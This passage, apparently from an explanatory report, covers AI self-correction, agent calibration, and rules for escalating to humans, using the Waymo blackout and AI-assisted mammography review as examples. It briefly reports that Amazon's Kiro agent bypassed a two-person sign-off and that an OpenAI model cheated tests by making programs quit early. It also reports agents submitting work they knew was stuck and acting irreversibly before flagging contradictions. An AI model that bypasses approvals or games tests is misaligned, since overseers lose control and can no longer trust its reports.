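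*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models recover from a planted error. Each model began a solution, another model altered it, and the first model continued as if the altered text were its own. In one problem, the altered solution used an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay instead of the 1.2 given in the question. On the GSM8K maths problems, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 10.8% for the small model Command R7B and from 96.4% to 43.1% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%.

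Llama had no special reasoning training, yet it caught and corrected the overtime error. Training for reasoning therefore seems to strengthen an ability that ordinary models already have. But the ability can be narrow. QwQ, another reasoning model, reached 66.4% when it continued its own altered working but 24.0% when it continued another model's. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones, which were plausible enough for the model to produce.

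Tsui likewise found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. But a separate review afterwards helps less if a model already corrects itself while working. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods and found that they improved reasoning models only marginally, while taking more time.

### When a second look helps

A second look raises accuracy only if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the review, *r* the share of wrong answers it repairs and *d* the share of right answers it spoils. The change in accuracy is

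(1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. On review, it corrects 30 of its 100 wrong answers (30%) but spoils 45 of its 900 right ones (5%). Its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, even though it is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it had started at 60%, the same rates would have raised its accuracy to 69%, because a less accurate model has fewer right answers to spoil and more wrong ones to correct.

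The break-even accuracy is *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is about 86% in this example. Tie and colleagues measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. When the model wrote and answered checking questions about its draft, it repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, for a break-even point of about 84%. With a method that looks up outside evidence, it repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, for a break-even point of about 91%. These rates would probably change on easier or harder questions.

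In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models correct their own answers without outside feedback. One task, SAT, requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Another, BBEH, is a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The figures are percentages of all questions.

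| Model and task | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 could check its answers against explicit conditions, it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, but on BBEH questions it did this to 38% of its right answers. Gemini's small improvement on BBEH was not statistically significant. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. A model that nearly always revises is probably reacting to the request rather than to an error it has found.

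A model can appear to correct an error without changing its answer. If it runs out of space before stating the answer, a scoring program marks it wrong, and a second attempt that states the same answer clearly then counts as a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated these cases from real changes of answer. In a small test of two very large models, scores rose by as much as 27.5 percentage points after review, but there was no net improvement among answers the program could read both times.

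This makes some of the larger published gains look doubtful. In the comparison by Tie and colleagues, a self-review method called Self-Refine raised the average score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing should score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests the program may have failed to read some of the first answers.

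Reviewing only the answers a model is unsure about rarely helped the models of up to 12 billion weights that Chen, Qu and Wang tested. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Confidence was a better guide in the larger models, but review improved few of their answers. Using the extra computation to generate new answers may work better. In Huang and colleagues' tests, taking the most common of nine separate answers raised GPT-3.5's score on school maths from 76.7% to 88.2%.

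### Errors over a long task

Small error rates matter more for an agent than for a model answering one question, because an agent may take hundreds of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of finishing without one rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

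That calculation assumes that checking never spoils a correct step. If it spoils 0.5% of them, the chance of finishing without an error is only about 50%. At 1% it is about 30%, which is worse than not checking. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore benefits from checking only if it makes very few false corrections.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models were less accurate at the hundredth turn than at the start, even when the earlier record contained no errors. If the error rate rose steadily from 1% to 2% over 100 steps, the chance of completing all of them without an error would be about 22%.

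Models made more errors when the record of earlier steps already contained some, and larger models were no less prone to this. This effect does not change the chance of a run with no errors, since it begins only after the first error, but it makes failed runs worse. The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned before answering.

Steps matter more when later steps build on them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a running count while doing simple tasks. Inserting extra blocks of text damaged the count far more than it damaged the tasks. A wrong count carries over into every later total, whereas a mistake in one task may affect nothing else.

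Estimating failures from the average error rate per step can also be too pessimistic, because errors can cluster. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but does all the others perfectly. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet 99% of its runs have no errors. Self-checking would help little with the remaining job, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will probably check its work against the same misunderstanding.

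### Checks from outside the model

An outside check gives the model information it can't get by rereading its work, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the model finds its own reasoning. Unit tests provide such a check for code. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A measurement shows what happened in the world, as when the refund agent reads the payee's name back from the bank.

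Such a check also protects right answers. Suppose the model that fell from 90% to 88.5% revises only when a test fails, and the test catches 80% of wrong answers and never fails a right one. If the model still repairs 30% of the errors it tries to fix, its accuracy rises to 92.4%, because it no longer changes right answers to wrong ones.

Tie and colleagues compared a method called Reflexion with and without outside tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, correction without tools lowered the average score from 80.8% to 69.5%, while correction with tools raised it to 88.0%. Reflexion was designed to use tools, so the comparison probably overstates how much tools help in general. CRITIC, another method that uses tools, lowered the average score on school maths by 9 points. Tools can also return outdated or irrelevant information, which the model may trust too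 much.

A test covers only what its author thought to include. A simple test in which a legitimate user tried to log in would have caught the coding agent's inverted access check. But if the same agent writes both the program and the test, it may build the same misunderstanding into each. An agent that keeps trying until its tests pass may also find a program that passes by luck, or learn to cheat, as OpenAI's model did when it made programs quit early. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

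Much of what people ask AI models to do has no reliable outside check. No program can settle whether a summary is fair or a letter is tactful, and it may be impossible to check a forecast until it is too late to use it. Stav and colleagues found that self-correction helped more on tasks with answers that are easier to verify. It did little or no good on tasks such as recommending films, which are hard to verify and involve little reasoning. A different reader may notice what the model missed, but finding some errors requires facts that only one person knows. The bank can confirm the name on the account that received the £80, but only the customer knows whom she meant by "the buyer".

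## When an automated system should stop and ask a person

When an agent cannot settle a doubt by checking its own work, it can ask a person. Asking takes that person's time and delays the task, and the answer may be wrong. The agent therefore needs a rule for deciding which doubts are worth asking about.

### Comparing the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake

Chow (1957) worked out such a rule for machines that read printed characters. The machine could name a character or reject it as too uncertain. Chow gave a cost to each kind of error, to a rejection and to a correct reading, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Researchers now call the choice not to answer the reject option. In the notation of *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the threshold depends on the ratio

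(w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c)

where w_r is the cost of rejecting a case, w_c the cost of getting it right and w_e the cost of getting it wrong. The machine should reject a case when its chance of error is higher than this ratio.

For an agent that asks a person, the cost of rejecting has two parts: the question itself and the person's own mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *L* the loss from a mistake, *q* the cost of a question and *e* the chance that the person gets it wrong. Acting costs *pL* on average and asking costs *q* + *eL*, so the agent should ask when

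*p* > *q*/*L* + *e*

Suppose a mistake costs $500, asking a person costs $5, and the person is wrong 1% of the time. Asking costs $5 + 0.01 × $500 = $10 on average. Acting without asking costs the same when the agent's chance of error is 2%, so the agent should ask above 2% and act below it. Asking saves $20 on average when the agent's chance of error is 6%, but wastes $5 when it is 1%.

The threshold for asking a person is lower for irreversible actions because nobody can recover any of the loss afterwards. The table again assumes that asking costs $5 and that the error rate is 1%.

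| Action | Loss from a mistake | Ask above |
|---|---|---|
| An edit that takes a few minutes to undo | $20 | 26% |
| A payment the bank will usually reverse | $100 | 6% |
| A payment nobody can recover | $500 | 2% |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer database | $500,000 | 1.001% |

The threshold never falls below the person's error rate, so the thresholds in the last two rows are close although the losses differ a thousandfold. Even after a $5 question, a 1% error rate on a $500,000 decision leaves an expected loss of $5,000, so it would make sense to spend far more on the answer. If an hour of careful checking costs $50 and cuts the person's error rate to 0.1%, the expected cost of asking falls from $5,005 to $550, and the threshold falls to 0.11%.

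In some cases, a system should never ask a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that a random guess between two possible answers is wrong half the time. If asking is more than half as bad as making a mistake, guessing is better on average.

### Why confidence has to match results

The rule only works if the agent's estimate of *p* is roughly right. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that about 90% of the actions it rates at 90% turn out well. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence in each of 1,000 payments, but 100 are wrong. It will ask about none and lose $50,000, whereas asking about all of them would have cost $10,000.

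*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the agent only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. But this is hard to check when the threshold is low. A company would need to see about 150 actions of the same kind without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 2%. Estimates also tend to be less accurate for some kinds of case than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

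AI agents tend to be badly overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked separate copies of the same models how likely the finished work was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
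| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before starting work, Gemini predicted an average 99% chance of success, but it failed on more than three-quarters of the tasks. An agent that confident would never ask for help under the 2% rule. The models often became less confident partway through, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks they went on to complete as on tasks they failed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted people for little benefit.

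Calibration alone would not solve this. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks and predicts a 35% chance of success every time is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show which tasks need help. Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated GPT's calibration error by rescaling its predictions to fit actual results. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the predictions, and GPT had scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure only about 58% of the time.

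Training can make an agent somewhat better at predicting its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating confidence that matches the final outcome of the whole task. In a simulated household, the typical gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent needs to do when deciding whether to stop halfway.

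On long tasks, an agent can be calibrated at every step and still misjudge how often the whole task will succeed, because the chance of finishing without an error depends on whether errors cluster in the same runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and reports that errors in real runs were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) instead uses a separate, simple model trained to estimate confidence from signals across the whole run.

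### Learning when the person would do better

Chow's rule assumes the cost of rejection is known, but a person who is right 99% of the time overall may do much worse on the cases an agent finds hard. Suppose a shop's agent handles two kinds of refund claim and, as before, a mistake costs $500 and asking a person costs $5.

| Kind of claim | Agent's error rate | Clerk's error rate | Saving from asking |
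|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred receipts | 10% | 15% | −$30 |
| Ambiguous messages | 4% | 0.5% | $12.50 |

If an agent asked about the cases it was least certain of, it would send the clerk the blurred receipts, which the clerk reads even less accurately than the agent does. It should send the ambiguous messages, where the clerk can help more, even though the agent is more confident about them than about the receipts.

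Learning to defer means training a system to make this comparison. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their system learns when to decide a case and when to pass it to a person, and its training takes account of that person's accuracy and biases. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a version in which "defer" is one more answer the model can choose. The training data include both the correct answer and the expert's answer to each case, so the model learns to defer where the expert tends to be right and the model does not.

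Learning when to defer to a person requires records of what people decided and what turned out to be correct. Many organisations have the decisions but never find out which were wrong. What the system has learned can also go out of date. If a trainee replaces an experienced clerk, the system will keep deferring as if the experienced clerk were still handling the cases. Once clerks see only the cases the system sends them, nobody collects new evidence about how they would have handled the rest.

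### How well agents judge when to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, one task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where a model passed if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

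| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% with full information to 1–9% when some was missing. The GPT models seldom noticed the gaps, while Gemini noticed more of them in the database tasks but asked many irrelevant questions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

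The pass rates understate the agents' judgement, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a task only 41% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a fairer measure, but it is also low.

Asking everything at the start would not have helped much, because many questions only occur to an agent once it has begun the work. Claude resolved 11% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could read only the written request, compared with 61% when it could explore the database.

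Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for a relevant question and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus for the share of gaps it found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected score whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the reward sets an escalation threshold much as Chow's costs do. The model improved on new tasks of the same kind, and training on database tasks also helped it with programming. However, there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

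*HiL-Bench* measures whether agents ask for missing information. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they hold back more broadly, by refusing as well as asking. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and stop in the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right, so an agent that always acted or always stopped would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop.

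The models did not seem to stop more readily before consequential actions. When they should have stopped, they declined or asked in 63% of the tasks that involved changing something and 62% of those that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it. A rule that made the agent check the whole request before its first irreversible step might have prevented those failures, whereas better access to information would not have.

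A question also has to produce a useful answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) examined planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, using 79 sessions with 19 people. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how much agents gain by asking. The agents were also poor at choosing what to ask about, uncovering 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of those that would not.

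If a person leaves out the crucial fact 43% of the time, assuming a 1% error rate is far too optimistic for that kind of question. A more specific question may help, because "Is Maria still unavailable on Thursday?" is harder to answer incompletely than "Does this plan look right?"

### What people and agents do in practice

Tests put agents in situations where the test designers have already decided that the agent should ask a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies ordinary use instead. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of nearly a million actions that its customers' own agents took.

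By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does from the user's message until it stops.) Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

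That explanation is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks. The study also covers people who signed up after September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user. Some of the difference may exist because heavy users behave differently from other people, not because people change as they gain experience. We also can't tell from a rise in interruptions how many mistakes went unnoticed.

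Anthropic sorted the reasons for stopping using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
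| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops had little to do with catching errors. In some, Claude offered the user a choice of approaches, and in others the user interrupted because she had enough help. The largest group of interruptions is more worrying because it includes cases where Claude carried on without information it could have asked for.

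Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Neither result shows that Claude asked at the right moments. An agent could ask more questions on hard tasks and still miss most of the gaps, as the agents in *HiL-Bench* did.

Among customers' agents, a person appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is 8,000 in every million. Claude produced these labels, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower.

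The study covers one provider between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who can often test an agent's work before anyone relies on it. Someone supervising an agent that gives medical or legal advice may not be able to spot a mistake in time to interrupt.

### When more requests arrive than people can answer

The calculations so far assume that somebody is free to answer. Suppose 20 operators can each handle 30 requests an hour, for a total of 600. If 900 arrive each hour, the operators fall 300 further behind every hour. A request that arrives after one hour waits 30 minutes, and one that arrives after two hours waits an hour. If arrivals then drop to 500 an hour, the operators can clear only 100 of the 600 waiting requests each hour, so the backlog lasts another six hours.

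Queues also form before a team reaches its limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. If one operator takes an average of two minutes per request, and both arrivals and handling times vary at random, the standard formula gives an average wait of 8 minutes when the operator is busy 80% of the time and 38 minutes at 95%. Waits are much shorter when twenty operators share one queue, since somebody is more likely to be free. But no arrangement of the queue can stop the backlog from growing if 900 requests keep arriving and the team can answer only 600.

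Delay also changes the escalation rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting varies from case to case. If each minute of waiting costs $1, the 30-minute queue raises the cost of a question from $5 to $35, and the threshold in the $500 example rises from 2% to 8%. After two hours of overload it is 14%. Agents that could see the queue would then ask only about more doubtful cases, which would help shorten it. But asking less often could be dangerous if whatever filled the queue also made the agents more likely to be wrong.

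On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis operated by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. In certain situations, Waymo's cars send questions to remote staff, who answer them, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

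CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reprints Waymo's own account. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The power cut also caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. The cars could often manage, as the 7,000 crossings show, but we can't tell how far the requests exceeded what staff could handle without knowing how many requests there were and how many staff were on duty.

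Each request may have been reasonable by itself. If a check normally takes a few seconds and a mistake at a junction could injure someone, a car following the escalation rule should ask even when it is probably right. But the same power cut prompted many cars to ask at once. Staffing based on an average day will be inadequate when many requests have a common cause.

Waymo attributed most of the citywide gridlock to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled traffic signals, in a statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) reported at a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services.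 An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed its responses to calls on the hotline for emergency crews.

More operators would have shortened the queue, but the cars were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and the internet, noted that staff may need to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Grouping the requests might also have let other cars reuse a person's confirmation that the lights at a junction were out, until conditions there changed.

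### Who should answer, and what to do if nobody does

A request should go to someone who has the missing information or the authority to decide, and who can reply in time. The person with the information may not be the one with the authority. In the refund example, the agent should ask the customer whom she meant by "the buyer", but it needs a clerk's permission to send the refund to a different card. If the agent needs only a fact that a database contains, it should look there first.

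A program can also decide which actions need a person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that first checks each action for signs that it could be destructive, instead of asking the user about every file change and command. People then get fewer routine requests, which they may otherwise approve without reading, but it matters more when the classifier misses a destructive action.

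Requests for help should not go by default to whoever is nearby. At the San Francisco hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its disabled cars. The crews could reach the cars, but they had fires and medical emergencies to deal with.

Before an agent sends a request, its operator should decide how long the agent will wait, whom it will try next and what it will do if nobody replies. If nobody replies about a refund, the agent should usually hold the payment and tell the customer about the delay. It should not treat silence as approval for an irreversible action, since the person may not have seen the request. For a minor action that the agent can fully undo, it may be better to proceed and notify someone.

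Waiting for a person isn't always safe. A held refund is a nuisance, but a car that stops in a junction can delay an ambulance. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025) reports that after the power cut, Waymo updated its software so that cars would act more decisively in large outages and pull over safely without overwhelming the remote staff. Pulling over is a better default than stopping in traffic, but the car must be able to find a clear space and reach it without help.

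The default action also has to work when the connection fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block the roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. A car that needs permission to pull over could stay in the road until the network recovers, even if operators are available.

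## Review by a colleague, human or machine

A clerk can answer a refund agent's question only if the agent asks it, and agents, like people, often make mistakes without noticing anything to ask about. A second review, meaning a check by a person or model that did not produce the work, can catch these mistakes because it does not depend on the author having doubts.

The strictest version is the two-person rule. The US military requires two authorised people to be present with a nuclear weapon, and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other departs from it. Companies apply the same rule to large payments, which one employee enters and another releases. This protects against fraud as well as error, since a thief then needs an accomplice. But the system has to enforce the rule. Amazon's system did not, and its Kiro agent bypassed a two-person sign-off.

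In code review, a programmer submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the shared code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes the purposes of code review as detecting defects, enforcing a project's standards and keeping the code in good condition over the long term.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the original evidence, not just the agent's summary of it, and needs enough time to read it, enough knowledge to judge it, and the freedom to say no. A junior clerk who countersigns her manager's payments may have the evidence, time and knowledge but still approve every payment because she isn't free to refuse.

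Expert reviewers can be unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and rerunning the review would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers.

A record of approval doesn't show whether the reviewer had what she needed. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed the files telling coding agents how to behave in a project. About 72% received no substantive review, meaning nobody wrote a comment evaluating the instructions. In 69% of cases the edit was part of a larger change, so a reviewer could approve the whole change without reading the edit. One careless line in such a file can affect everything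 the agent does afterwards, and the usual automatic tests will not flag it.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of what the first one missed, so together they miss 1%. More generally, if each reviewer misses an error with probability *m*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

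*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors (*m* = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (*ρ* = 0.5), the share of errors that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second reviewer therefore catches 45% of the errors that got past the first. If the correlation is 1, she catches none of them.

Reviewers can miss the same errors without speaking to each other. Suppose that of 1,000 errors, 800 are too obvious to miss, and 200 are subtle enough that two reviewers each independently miss half. Each reviewer misses 100 errors, or 10%. Both miss about 50 of the same errors, because all their misses fall among the same 200. If their misses were independent across all 1,000 errors, both would miss only about 10. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44.

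Reviewers are also more likely to miss the same errors when they rely on the same incomplete evidence, learned from the same teachers or follow the same checklist. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved the work may read it less carefully, and the colleague may have been less careful because someone else was going to check it. Someone who checks different evidence, such as the bank's record of who owns an account, may therefore catch more of the remaining errors than a third person who reads the same order.

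### Two radiologists, or one with AI

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, sometimes with a meeting or a third reader to settle disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer, and that programmes are short of staff.

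The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could reduce the need for a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* says the software also highlighted suspicious areas.

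The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram but missed, while others grew later. The interval cancer rates below come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and most of the other figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

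| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The 12% difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant: there were roughly 82 with AI support and 93 with double reading, among about 53,000 women in each group. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it did. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the result.

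The increase in cancers found at screening is larger but harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European position paper notes that most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but longer follow-up is needed to show whether finding them early saved lives.

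In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, and the software showed the radiologist where to look. The trial therefore did not test AI as a replacement for all human review or as an independent second reader. Some evidence suggests that software and people find the same cancers difficult. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers were not yet there to see, so this gap overstates how far the cancers that software and people find difficult overlap.

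*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists worked without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This makes better use of the AI as an independent reviewer, but does not reduce the amount of reading.

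### Models reviewing models

Having a second AI model review the first one's work costs much less than having a second radiologist do it, but it works less well if the models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

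These percentages measure how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not the *ρ* in the formula. They matter when a reviewer solves the problem itself and compares answers. Suppose the reviewer is also wrong in 40% of the cases where the author is wrong. If it gives the author's wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, it will approve 24% of the author's errors, compared with about 13% if it chose among three wrong answers at random.

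Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones because it marked some of their right answers wrong. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, since two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error when the key is wrong.

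The same pattern appears in longer reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the judgments of 45 scientists to compare human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI therefore leaves a panel almost as varied, but an all-AI panel is more repetitive. The AI reviewers also raised points that no human reviewer did, and 81.8% of those were correct.

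Review by an AI agent is sometimes closer to a model checking its own work than to review by a colleague. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed code written by an agent. In 94% of them, the same agent had written the code.

### How much AI code reviewers catch

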